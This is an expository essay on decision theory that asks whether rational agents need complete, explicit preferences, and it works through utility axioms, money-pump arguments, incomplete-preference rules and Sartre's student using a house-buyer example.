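# Why rational choice needs explicit preferences, and why agents often lack them

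## What a preference is and what makes one hard to have

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, where an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Its central rule is that an agent should take the option whose expected outcome it most prefers. Theorists have written a great deal about the "expected" part, which involves probability, but they have mostly taken preferences as given and required only that they be consistent.

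But an agent can face a choice with no preference to apply. *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* (van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, 2010) describes a house buyer in this position. The buyer, who lives in a suburb and has just had a raise, can buy one of two houses offered by a broker or stay put.

| | Present home | Downtown house | Village house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | suburb | downtown | village |
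| Floor area (square metres) | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Price to pay | $0 | $220,000 | $190,000 |

The buyer knows its own home but is unfamiliar with the other two, and it cannot say whether it prefers either of them to its own. It starts without a ranking of the houses, but it does want to spend little, have fun and be comfortable. Van der Weide and colleagues show how it might argue from these wishes to a choice.

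### The basic terms

An option is something the agent can choose to do, such as buying one house, buying the other, or staying. An outcome is everything that follows from an option and matters to the agent. Van der Weide and colleagues deliberately define outcomes broadly enough to include effects far in the future and even how pleasant the action itself was. An aspect (or attribute) is a feature on which outcomes can differ, such as price or quietness.

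A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another, all things considered. It is subjective because it belongs to a particular agent, and comparative because it concerns two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses these features to distinguish a preference from an impersonal claim that one thing is better than another, and from a remark about a single thing, such as "this house is good".

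Logicians usually define other preference relations in terms of one, "at least as good as". For any two outcomes A and B, we can ask an agent whether A is at least as good as B, and whether B is at least as good as A. The two answers together show whether the agent prefers one outcome, is indifferent between them, or doesn't rank them.

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | The agent |
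|---|---|---|
| yes | no | prefers A |
| no | yes | prefers B |
| yes | yes | is indifferent |
| no | no | leaves A and B unranked |

Indifference is easy to confuse with the absence of a ranking, since in both cases the agent has no favourite. A small improvement to one option distinguishes them. If the buyer were indifferent between its present home and the village house, a $500 discount on the village house would make it prefer that house. If the buyer had not ranked the two, it could welcome the discount and still have no preference between them.

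Completeness requires that, of any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, which rules out the bottom row of the table. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This lets an agent infer some comparisons from others. If a buyer prefers the village house to its current home, and its current home to the downtown house, then it also prefers the village house to the downtown one. But a buyer that knows only that it prefers either new house to staying can't infer how the two new houses compare.

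A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome always gets the higher number. "Utility" once meant an amount of pleasure, but in modern use the ranking comes first and theorists construct the numbers to match it. If only the order matters, 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking as well as 300, 20 and 1. The numbers can reproduce the ranking exactly only if it is complete and transitive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can still give every preferred outcome a higher number when the ranking is incomplete, but a higher number no longer implies a preference, because outcomes that the agent has not ranked receive numbers too.

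Order alone is too little once chance enters. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(option) = Σ p(outcome, given the option) × u(outcome)

This average is meaningful only if the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure these gaps with gambles. If the buyer did rank the village house first, its home next and the downtown house last, we could give the village house the number 1 and the downtown house 0. We could then offer the buyer a choice between keeping its home for certain and a gamble that yields the village house with probability p and the downtown house otherwise. The gamble has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. If the buyer is indifferent when p is 0.7, its home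 has utility 0.7.

Every step of this construction requires the agent to have a preference, first among the houses and then between a house and a gamble. A buyer without these preferences cannot assign numerical utilities to the houses. *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023), a post on the London School of Economics philosophy blog, lists two practical limits on maximising expected utility: an agent may have too little evidence to give outcomes precise probabilities, and too little experience to give them determinate values.

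### Three difficulties

An agent can have a full description of an outcome it has never experienced and still have no settled place for that outcome in its ranking. The buyer, for example, has never lived downtown or in a village. A visit or a survey could supply missing facts, such as how loud the street is at night. But even with all those facts, the buyer might not know how much they would mind the noise, or how much they would come to enjoy having friends around the corner.

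Bradley and Drechsler (2013) draw this distinction in *Types of Uncertainty*. They start from Savage's 1954 treatment of decisions under uncertainty, which is still the best known. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and does not know whether the sixth is rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer, or throw it away. The cook is uncertain only about the egg, and knows what each action would lead to in either case and how desirable each result is. Given a probability that the egg is rotten, the cook can calculate which action is best. The house buyer could know every fact about the houses and still be unable to choose, because they do not know what value to attach to the consequences. Bradley and Drechsler call this ethical uncertainty, although it need not involve morality.

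The buyer could treat its own future liking for the downtown house as one more unknown fact, put a probability on it, and carry on as the cook does. Bradley and Drechsler accept that one can often convert one kind of uncertainty into another, at least in part. But they argue that the remaining uncertainty is more severe, because the agent now has to judge the probability of something about which it has even less to go on. If they are right, the buyer still has a problem, but it now lies in judging that probability.

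Even a buyer who had lived in all three houses would face another difficulty, because the aspects conflict. Besides price and size, Van der Weide and colleagues have the buyer compare the houses on quietness and on centrality, which the buyer connects with fun. The village house is cheaper, larger and quieter than the downtown house, but less central. It is larger, quieter and more central than the present home, but would cost the buyer $190,000. The present home is cheaper, larger and quieter than the downtown house, but less central. So no house can be ruled out. All three lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one aspect without loss on another.

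The buyer's choice involves no uncertainty. The buyer can read each order off the broker's sheet and its own tastes, but it still needs some way to weigh a gain in size against a loss in centrality, perhaps by giving each aspect a numerical weight. In *Arguing to Motivate Decisions*, van der Weide (2011) also separates this difficulty from uncertainty, using the example of a fire commander who arrives at a burning factory with toxic chemicals and people trapped inside. The commander does not know exactly what the situation is or what each action will lead to, and must also weigh the safety of the victims, the crew and the neighbours, damage to the environment and the cost of closing roads. These aspects differ in kind, and van der Weide observes that they make the decision hard even if the outcomes are certain. Doctors face a milder form of this problem every day. *Artificial Intelligence: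 Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preference*, lists suffering, life expectancy, quality of life, cost and the risk of a lawsuit among the things a doctor has to trade off, and adds that they invariably conflict.

The last difficulty is that each outcome stretches over years, and the broker's sheet has no row for time. The buyer pays at the start, or in instalments over decades, while the pleasures and annoyances of the house come later and unevenly. Ranking two houses means comparing everything that happens over those years, and a buyer can know how good or bad each moment would be without knowing how much weight to give the twentieth year relative to the first.

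The buyer's tastes may also change. March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, observed that rational choice involves two guesses, one about future consequences and one about future preferences. Only the first is ordinary uncertainty, and theorists had given it most of their attention. The second is partly a forecast. But even if the buyer knew that it would go out most evenings for five years and then want quiet more than anything else, it would still have to decide whether to choose by the ranking it has when it signs or by the one it will have later, and no further fact about the future would settle that.

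### What the word "preference" covers

People use "preference" for several things, and some arguments about whether an agent "really" has one come down to this. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four uses, of which three matter for choice. (The fourth is favouring, as when an employer gives preference to certain applicants.)

A preference can be a liking, as when Hausman's dog enjoys ground beef more than dry food. It can also be a disposition to choose. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad wants to know which she will take, not why. Or it can be an overall judgment, which takes into account everything the agent considers relevant. Hausman contrasts this with a partial judgment, which is based on only one criterion. In his example, Margaret Thatcher might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds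 but favoured strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. To have an overall preference, she would have had to resolve the conflict between these two judgments.

Enjoyment, judgment and habit can differ within a single buyer. It may enjoy the downtown house most, judge its present home the best choice overall, and have a habit of saying yes to brokers, which will lead it to buy in the village.

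Hausman holds that economists mostly use "preference" to mean the overall judgment, and that they should. Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2022), rejects both claims and argues that economics does not need a definition of this kind. Angner may be right about economics, where the task is often to explain or predict what people do. But a buyer trying to work out what to do still needs to form an overall judgment. A prediction of its own behaviour would not help it, and a liking is only one consideration among several.

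A preference is explicit if the agent can state or compute it before choosing, and inferred if an observer infers it from the agent's choices afterwards. Under the simplest rule for inferring preferences, which economists call revealed preference, X counts as at least as good as Y for the agent if the agent has ever chosen X from a set that also contained Y.

Suppose the buyer cannot decide and stays in the suburb. The rule then counts the buyer's present home as at least as good as both new houses, though the buyer made no such judgment. More generally, if the observer sees what the agent chooses from every possible set of options, the inferred ranking must be complete, because the agent always ends up doing something. The rule infers either a preference or an indifference between any two outcomes and cannot leave them unranked.

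The rule can also miss definite preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had been an orange as well. Because she chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and would choose an apple over nothing in the second, the rule counts her as indifferent between them, even though she wants the apple and does not want to be rude. The rule can also mislead when an agent has false beliefs. A buyer who chooses the downtown house because they mistakenly believe the street is quiet has not shown a preference for noise.

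Some economists answer that preferences are just patterns in choice, so there is no hidden ranking for the rule to get wrong. Their opponents say that preferences are states of mind, which people have and machines and institutions lack. The notion of an explicit preference does not depend on which side is right. A firm that scores bids by a written formula can compute its ranking before it signs anything, whether or not firms have minds. The buyer cannot compute a ranking on the day it meets the broker.

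### Four views of the buyer's position

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a buyer in this state has or lacks, and in particular about whether there is one correct way to fill the gap in its ranking, or several, or none. Four views have shaped the debate:

- A rational agent must rank every pair of outcomes, so a buyer that cannot compare the houses has not yet met the standard that rational choice sets.
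- A rational agent may leave some outcomes unranked, so the buyer can be fully rational without a ranking and may choose any house to which it prefers no other.
- People form many of their preferences at the moment of choice, so the buyer has no finished ranking to discover, and the one it arrives at may depend on how the broker puts the question.
- Preferences follow from reasons, so the buyer can derive a ranking from the considerations that move it, and can expect the ranking to change when they do.

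## The view that a rational agent must rank every pair of outcomes

According to the standard theory of rational choice, a buyer falls short of what rationality requires until it ranks the three houses, even if it has a good excuse, such as never having lived downtown or in a village. Defenders of this view start from a theorem that represents a complete ranking as a utility function. They then try to show that gaps in an agent's ranking can leave it worse off.

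### From four axioms to a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Getting the village house for certain is a lottery with a single outcome. One can mix two lotteries by tossing a weighted coin to decide which to play, and the mixture is also a lottery. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) states the four conditions, or axioms, that the agent's preferences must meet. In the table, P, Q and R are any lotteries, P ≿ Q means that P is at least as good as Q for the agent, and P ≻ Q means that the agent prefers P to Q.

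| Axiom | What it requires | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other | P ≿ Q or Q ≿ P |
| Transitivity | If P is at least as good as Q, and Q as R, then P is at least as good as R | if P ≿ Q and Q ≿ R, then P ≿ R |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, some mixture of P and R is better than Q and another is worse | if P ≻ Q ≻ R, then αP + (1 − α)R ≻ Q ≻ βP + (1 − β)R for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 |
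| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | if P ≻ Q, then αP + (1 − α)R ≻ αQ + (1 − α)R whenever 0 < α ≤ 1, and likewise for indifference |

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is worth taking. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of someone who would rather have two candy bars than one but would not accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. The argument for independence is that if the coin selects R, the agent gets R whichever mixture it chose, so R should not affect the choice. People violate independence in some well-known experiments, and Li notes that it is often the most controversial of the four axioms.

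If an agent meets all four conditions, we can measure any outcome as we measured the buyer's home, with gambles that yield the best outcome (utility 1) with probability p and the worst (utility 0) otherwise. By independence, the agent always prefers a higher p. It prefers the gamble to the middle outcome when p is high enough, and the middle outcome to the gamble when p is low enough. Continuity ensures that it prefers neither at the exact p where its preference switches. Completeness implies that an agent that prefers neither is indifferent, so this p is the outcome's utility.

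Independence also lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with the gamble the agent finds equally good. After we replace them all, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total probability of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility. An agent that prefers a higher chance of the best outcome therefore prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose again that the buyer ranks the village house first, its present home second and the downtown house last, and its present home has utility 0.7. The buyer can stay where it is. It can bid for the village house on condition that it sells its home afterwards, and the seller will accept that bid with probability 0.3. Or it can sell its home first and bid with the cash, which raises the probability to 0.6, but if that bid fails, only the downtown house will be left.

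| Plan | Chance of village house | Chance of present home | Chance of downtown house | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Conditional bid | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Sell first | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

Under the conditional bid, the buyer has a 0.3 chance of getting the village house and a 0.7 chance of keeping its home. It finds keeping the home as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the village house, so the plan is as good to it as a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 chance of the village house. This makes the conditional bid better than the other two plans. The scale's endpoints of 1 and 0 are arbitrary. With 100 and 20 instead, the home would get 76 and the plans would keep their order.

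Li also wrote the axioms and the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. This adds only limited assurance, because Li's version of continuity also covers cases where Q is exactly as good as P. If Q is P, the axiom requires some mixture of P and something worse to be better than P, which contradicts independence. So no agent with any strict preference could satisfy Li's axioms as written. The usual version of continuity, given in the table, avoids the problem, and the standard proof is sound.

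Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent already knows the probabilities. Savage dropped this assumption ten years later. He treated an option as a function from states of the world, such as "the egg is rotten", to outcomes, and his first axiom again required a complete and transitive ranking of these functions. From the ranking he recovered a utility for each outcome and a probability for each state. Suppose the buyer can choose between a bet that pays $100 if the downtown street turns out to be quiet and a bet that pays $100 if a die lands on 1 or 2. If it prefers the bet on the street, it must think the probability of a quiet street is more than one in three.

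In exchange, Savage requires the agent to rank far more things, namely every function from states to outcomes. These include functions that nobody could offer the agent, such as getting the village house if the downtown street is noisy and the downtown house if it is quiet. With three houses and ten possible states, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, functions in all.

### What goes missing without completeness

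A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so a single function cannot represent a ranking that leaves some pairs out, though a set of functions can. Suppose that, in the construction above, the buyer still ranks the village house above its home and its home above the downtown house, but is unsure by how much. It prefers the gamble to its home when p is above 0.8 and prefers its home when p is below 0.4. Between those values it prefers neither, and no single value of p makes it indifferent. Its home then has no definite utility, and the buyer cannot rank staying against selling first, which gives it a 0.6 chance of the village house. It can still rank the conditional bid above staying, because that plan replaces some chance of its home with a chance of a house it prefers.

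Gaps can also leave the rule "choose the most preferred option" with nothing to select. If the buyer has not ranked any of the three houses against another, none of them is at least as good as the rest. A weaker rule, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, permits any option unless the agent prefers another to it. That rule permits all three houses, so it doesn't help the buyer choose.

A gap in an agent's preferences may not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person choosing among five objects. She knows that she prefers the first to all the others, so she doesn't need to rank the other four. A defender of completeness can reply that agents rarely know which options they will have. If someone else takes the first object, for example, she will need to rank the other four.

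Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who built the framework, doubted that completeness was an appropriate idealisation. Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*, 2026). The construction shows why completeness makes the theory simpler, but that convenience is a weak reason to call the buyer irrational.

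### Forced choice

A more direct argument for completeness uses the rule of revealed preference. The buyer has to live somewhere, so whatever it does, it treats one house as at least as good as the others. If this argument is right, anything that acts has complete preferences, whether or not it can report them.

Economists who infer preferences in this way add a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, an agent that chooses X when it could have had Y should not choose Y and reject X from another set of options that includes both. If an agent's choices from every possible set of options satisfy this condition, they match some complete and transitive ranking.

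The usual objection is that an agent can pick an option without preferring it. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay to water. Petersen borrows Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices that an agent's preferences permit, the ones they require and the one it actually makes, and behaviour shows only the last of these. If the buyer tosses a coin and moves to the village, its preferences permitted all three houses and required none.

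An observer can sometimes tell a gap in preferences from indifference. A buyer with a gap might choose the full-price downtown house over the village house one day, and on another choose the village house over the downtown house with $500 off. An indifferent buyer would never turn down the discounted house for the village one. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), Eliaz and Ok showed in 2006 how to weaken the weak axiom so that an incomplete preference can account for an agent's choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* also reports data in which people violate completeness and transitivity together. So even an economist who looks only at choices has to decide which condition to impose before inferring a complete ranking from them.

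The forced-choice argument is also hard to reconcile with the view it is meant to support. If every agent that acts has complete preferences, then the buyer has them too, so it cannot fall short of a standard that requires them.

### Money pumps

Anyone who criticises the buyer has to show that gaps in a ranking do some harm. The best-known attempt adapts an argument for transitivity that goes back to Ramsey in the 1920s. In Gustafsson's version, a professor in 1955 holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays much better. But the professor also prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C, and A to B, because each is more prestigious and pays only a little less. The dean charges $20 for each exchange. The professor moves from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and ends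 up with the same contract and $60 less.

A professor who sees this coming can avoid it by stopping at C. Accepting B would lead the professor to pay to return to A, and the professor prefers C to having A and less money. Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a small payment to leave the professor with A. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B, and if the professor refuses that too, the last choice is between C and A. The professor would take C at the last choice. Expecting this, the professor would accept B one step earlier, because the professor prefers B to C. The professor therefore pays at the start to keep A, since refusing would mean ending up with B.

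Gustafsson does not claim that such deans are common. A money-pump argument, as he defines it, shows that an otherwise rational agent would in some possible situation pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing all the offers in advance. He holds that an agent's rationality cannot depend on whether it happens to meet an exploiter. The argument assumes that the agent would pay some amount, however small, for each exchange it prefers.

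The buyer's preferences contain a gap rather than such a cycle. But suppose the broker has sold the buyer the downtown house at $1,000 off. The broker now offers to swap it for the village house. The buyer prefers neither, so its preferences don't rule out the swap, and it agrees. The broker then offers to swap the village house for the downtown house at full price. If the $1,000 difference isn't enough to make the buyer prefer the village house, it may agree again. It would then have the house it began with, but without the discount.

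The buyer may make both swaps, but it may also keep the village house, in which case the broker has only exchanged one house for another. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing. Rather than rely on it, he looks for one in which the agent's preferences, together with plausible principles of rational choice, force it to lose.

He first argues that the buyer should have refused the first swap. The two swaps together are irrational, since they cost the buyer $1,000 for nothing. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs or preferences, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. The second cannot be, because by then the discount is gone whatever the buyer does, and the buyer is choosing between two things it has not ranked, so the first must be. And since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent does later, the first swap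 is irrational even if the buyer would go on to keep the village house. The buyer should therefore not give up a sure thing for a situation in which it might choose something worse, unless the situation might also lead to something better.

A buyer that follows this principle is safe from the two-swap pump, but Gustafsson uses the principle to build another pump. The buyer again starts with the downtown house at $1,000 off and knows that the broker will make up to four offers. The trading ends if the buyer accepts one.

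| Offer | If the buyer accepts | If the buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | downtown house, $500 off | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | downtown house, full price | goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | village house | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | village house plus a $500 fee | keeps downtown house, $1,000 off |

Assume that the buyer has not ranked the village house, with or without the fee, against the downtown house at any of these prices. Reasoning backward from the last offer, it sees that it might accept or refuse offer 4. Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave it with the village house plus a fee, which is worse than the village house without one, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the village house. By the precautionary principle, it would accept offer 3. At offer 2 it would then be choosing between the full-price downtown house and the village house, and might choose either. So refusing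 offer 1 might leave it with the downtown house at full price, which is worse than the same house at $500 off, and could not lead to anything better. The buyer therefore accepts offer 1 and gives up $500, although it could have kept the whole discount by refusing all four offers.

Gustafsson uses completeness in his later arguments for transitivity, continuity and the stronger forms of independence, so those arguments fail if this result fails.

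### Remembering what one turned down

But the buyer can refuse all four offers without ever choosing something it likes less. The professor, by contrast, could keep contract A without paying only by turning down C at the last step despite preferring it.

Gustafsson calls this reply the Conservative Approach, on which an agent that has adopted a plan follows it unless it prefers not to. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality *required* agents to do this, but he denies that it does. He argues that the buyer had a reason to reject the village house plus a fee only because it could have had the village house without one. By offer 4 that chance is gone, so it is a sunk cost, and the buyer has no reason to let it influence the remaining choice.

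In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes a claim common in writing on AI safety, that certain theorems prove that any agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a strategy worse than another available to it. He argues that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, has completeness as a premise, so it has no implications for an agent that lacks complete preferences, and it does not involve trades or losses. Showing that such an agent would lose by trading takes a money-pump argument, which requires further assumptions about how the agent chooses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) summarises Thornley's point as being that an agent can escape the pump if it never accepts an offer that it likes less than something it previously turned down.

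Petersen turns this idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers the plans still open to it and sets aside those that are unacceptable by its current preferences. Among the rest, it picks any plan that was not worse than another of its acceptable plans at an earlier point. The second condition only breaks ties, so the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences. In the two-swap case, the buyer may take the village house but may not then swap it for the full-price downtown house, because it could have had that same house for $1,000 less at the start. Given the four offers, it ends up with either the village house without a fee or the downtown house with the full discount.

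Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with an outcome worse than one it could have reached by a different plan, provided that its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result holds whether the agent aims for the plan it now likes best or reasons backwards from its later choices. For an agent that reasons backwards, it also extends to choices under uncertainty, even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen also shows that the condition on cycles is necessary, because without it an agent that reasons backwards can still make choices that leave it worse off.

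Gustafsson can accept all of this mathematics. He wants to know whether an agent with gaps could lose money without making any irrational choice. It could, by ignoring Petersen's rule, unless rationality requires that rule. Petersen and Thornley mostly want to know whether an agent with gaps is bound to lose, and it isn't, because it can follow the rule. The second question seems more useful to a person deciding how to live or an engineer designing a program, since they can simply adopt the rule. The drawback is that the buyer has to keep track of rejected options, which an agent with a single utility function can ignore.

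### Will the gaps close?

Some critics accept that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses, but expect it to fill the gaps anyway. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function. It reports the argument that the subagents would make contracts with one another that would complete the group's preferences.

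Suppose one side of the buyer cares about comfort and another about fun, and the buyer makes a swap only if neither side objects. A coin toss will decide which of two swaps the broker offers. The first would add 10 points of comfort and take away 1 point of fun, and the second would add 10 points of fun and take away 1 point of comfort. One side would object to each swap, so the buyer would refuse whichever was offered. But if the two sides agree in advance to allow either swap, each can expect to gain (10 − 1) / 2, or 4.5 points. After this bargain, the buyer will accept swaps that it had previously left unranked against what it already has.

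Petersen replies that if the buyer knew which offers might come, it chose a whole plan at the beginning, and its later choices only carry out that plan. Like the mule, it has become predictable without acquiring a new preference. If the buyer meets options it had never thought of, its choices may come to look more complete, but Petersen proves that some sets of options remain unranked however many choices it faces. A reader in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the gap-filling to the first step. The objection seems right about behaviour, since an observer who sees only what the buyer does after the bargain could describe it with one fixed set of trade-offs. But the buyer's preferences equally allowed a different bargain, with different trade-offs.

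In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) give an argument that involves no exploiter. It concerns which outcomes are better, morally or for the people in them, rather than what an agent prefers. We can illustrate it with two buyers and a fair coin. Assume that neither the downtown house nor the village house is better for either buyer, and that $1,000 off would not change this.

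| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first buyer | downtown house, $1,000 off | village house |
| Lottery 1, second buyer | village house | downtown house |
| Lottery 2, both buyers | downtown house | village house |

In both lotteries, each buyer has an even chance of getting either house, but in Lottery 1 the downtown house comes with a discount for the first buyer. Lottery 1 therefore gives the first buyer a better prospect than Lottery 2 does, and the second buyer an equally good one. The argument's first principle, a form of what economists call ex ante Pareto, implies that Lottery 1 is better.

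For any result of Lottery 1 and any result of Lottery 2, at least one buyer has the downtown house in one and the village house in the other, so neither result is better overall. Under the second principle, negative dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one possible result of the first is better than at least one possible result of the second. Lottery 1 is therefore not better than Lottery 2. If we accept both principles, we have to give up the assumption that the houses are incomparable.

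Someone who wants to keep the gaps could reject negative dominance. The buyer with two sides already violates it, since it welcomes an even chance of two swaps although it prefers neither to what it has. But a buyer that does this has a motive to make the bargain, and will then look more like an agent with a complete ranking. A buyer that accepts negative dominance has no such motive, but if it wants to do well by several people it will have to reject the Pareto principle. Such an agent must therefore reject one principle or the other to keep its gaps. It is less clear that doing so is irrational, because both principles are open to dispute.

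### From a complete ranking to an explicit one

Even if Gustafsson is right that the buyer ought to have a complete ranking, his money-pump argument doesn't help the buyer decide which house to put first. A ranking with the village house first satisfies the axioms as well as one with the downtown house first, and so would a ranking chosen at random.

The buyer also doesn't need to be able to state its ranking. The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can describe the agent as if it were maximising expected utility. The utilities are part of our description of the agent. A woman who has shopped at the same market for forty years may choose so consistently that an economist could work out a utility function from her receipts, even though she couldn't say how much extra she would pay for better butter.

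Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to arrive at a mental ranking if one were to compare the options. He thinks completeness requires only a short procedure for ranking any pair, much as a calculator stores a procedure for adding numbers rather than the sum of every pair. This answers the worry about ranking 59,049 functions one by one. On this view, a buyer that has not yet compared two houses may still have complete preferences over them. Its preferences are incomplete only if it would find neither house at least as good as the other after comparing them.

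To show that an agent needs *explicit* preferences, we have to make a further assumption about its situation. A program that computes its choices needs a procedure it can run before it acts. A buyer who sends a cousin to deal with the broker has to put their wishes into words, because the cousin can't consult the buyer's feelings on the day. An agent that has to explain its choice to someone else must be able to say what it ranked above what.

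These requirements support making preferences explicit, but none of them implies that preferences must be complete. The buyer could tell the cousin to refuse the downtown house at more than $220,000 and the village house at more than $190,000, and otherwise to take either one and not let a few hundred dollars decide between them. The cousin could follow these instructions and explain them to the broker, even though they don't rank the two houses.

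## The view that a rational agent may leave some outcomes unranked

The buyer who sends the cousin with these instructions has a gap in its ranking. On the second view, a buyer can have such a gap even if it knows everything relevant and reasons well. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), many decision theorists now accept that a theory of rationality should allow such gaps. They disagree about what the gap is, and so about what the buyer should do next.

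### Sartre's student

The best-known example comes from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). He describes a student who had to choose, during the Second World War, between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his mother. The student wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father was on bad terms with his mother and leaned towards collaboration, so the son was her only comfort. If he stayed, he would certainly help her, but only her. If he left, he would be serving a whole nation, but he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office.

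Sartre considered where the student might look for a ranking. According to Christian doctrine, he should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but he didn't know which road was harder, or whether he owed more to his mother or to his fellow fighters. According to Kant's ethics, he should never treat people merely as means, but he risked doing so whichever he chose. The student proposed to follow his strongest feeling. Sartre objected that the student could find out whether he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying, so he couldn't use the strength of that love to decide. Asking for advice wouldn't help either, because people choose an adviser knowing roughly what they will hear, and Sartre's own advice was "You are free, therefore choose".

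Sartre described a student torn between staying with his mother and fighting for his country, and concluded that no values exist before we choose them. The example also supports the more modest conclusion that the student may have definite values, and may be right that both his mother and his country matter, even if those values don't determine which option he prefers.

In Sartre's story, the student faces both this difficulty and ordinary uncertainty, since he doesn't know whether he would ever reach a battlefield. Wang removes the uncertainty by supposing that the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. Wang thinks the choice would be just as hard, because the student would still have to decide how much his contribution should count against his mother's welfare.

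### The small-improvement test

One might reply that the student is simply indifferent and should toss a coin. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to rule this out. It extends the discount test for the buyer into an argument:

1. The student prefers neither fighting to staying nor staying to fighting.
2. We improve one option slightly. Suppose that he would spend a week less in the Spanish camp. He prefers this improved version of fighting to the original.
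3. If he were indifferent between fighting and staying, he would have to prefer the improved version of fighting to staying.
4. He does not prefer it to staying.
5. So he is not indifferent between fighting and staying.

The third step follows from transitivity. If the student is indifferent, fighting is at least as good as staying for him, so improved fighting is too. If staying were also at least as good as improved fighting, then fighting would be at least as good as improved fighting, which contradicts the second step. He must therefore prefer improved fighting to staying.

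The student might still have no preference between his two options if one of them meant a month less in the camp, but he would presumably prefer that option if it guaranteed that he would personally shorten the war by a year.

The test is limited because it relies on what the student can tell about himself. Suppose a traveller lifts two heavy suitcases and can't tell which is heavier. If he slips a sheet of paper into one, he still can't tell. Yet either one suitcase is heavier or they weigh exactly the same. The student might likewise have a ranking that he can't detect. The test shows that he hasn't judged the options to be equal, but it takes a further argument to show that he has no ranking.

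### Utility theory without completeness

The economist and mathematician Robert Aumann showed that much of utility theory still holds without the assumption that an agent can compare every two alternatives. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without that assumption, partly because he doubted that rationality requires such comparisons. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the lottery when the chances are reversed, and be unwilling to name an exact break-even point. Aumann saw no reason why that person should have to name one.

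Aumann's theory still gives the agent a single utility function, though only of the weaker kind, in which a higher number need not imply a preference. In a correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. He showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the agent's ranking, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

Later theorists replaced the single utility function with a set of them. Suppose a buyer finds two ways of weighing the aspects of a house reasonable. The first gives more weight to living near the centre, and the second to space and quiet. Each is a complete utility function.

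| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown house | 7 | 4 |
| Downtown house, $1,000 off | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Village house | 5 | 6 |

The buyer prefers one house to another only if both functions give it a higher number. Both give the discounted downtown house a higher number than the full-price one, so the buyer prefers the discounted one. But the first function puts the downtown house above the village house and the second puts it below, so the buyer prefers neither. The discount doesn't change this, because the downtown house is still higher on the first function (7.1 to 5) and lower on the second (4.1 to 6). The buyer therefore shows the same pattern as Sartre's student.

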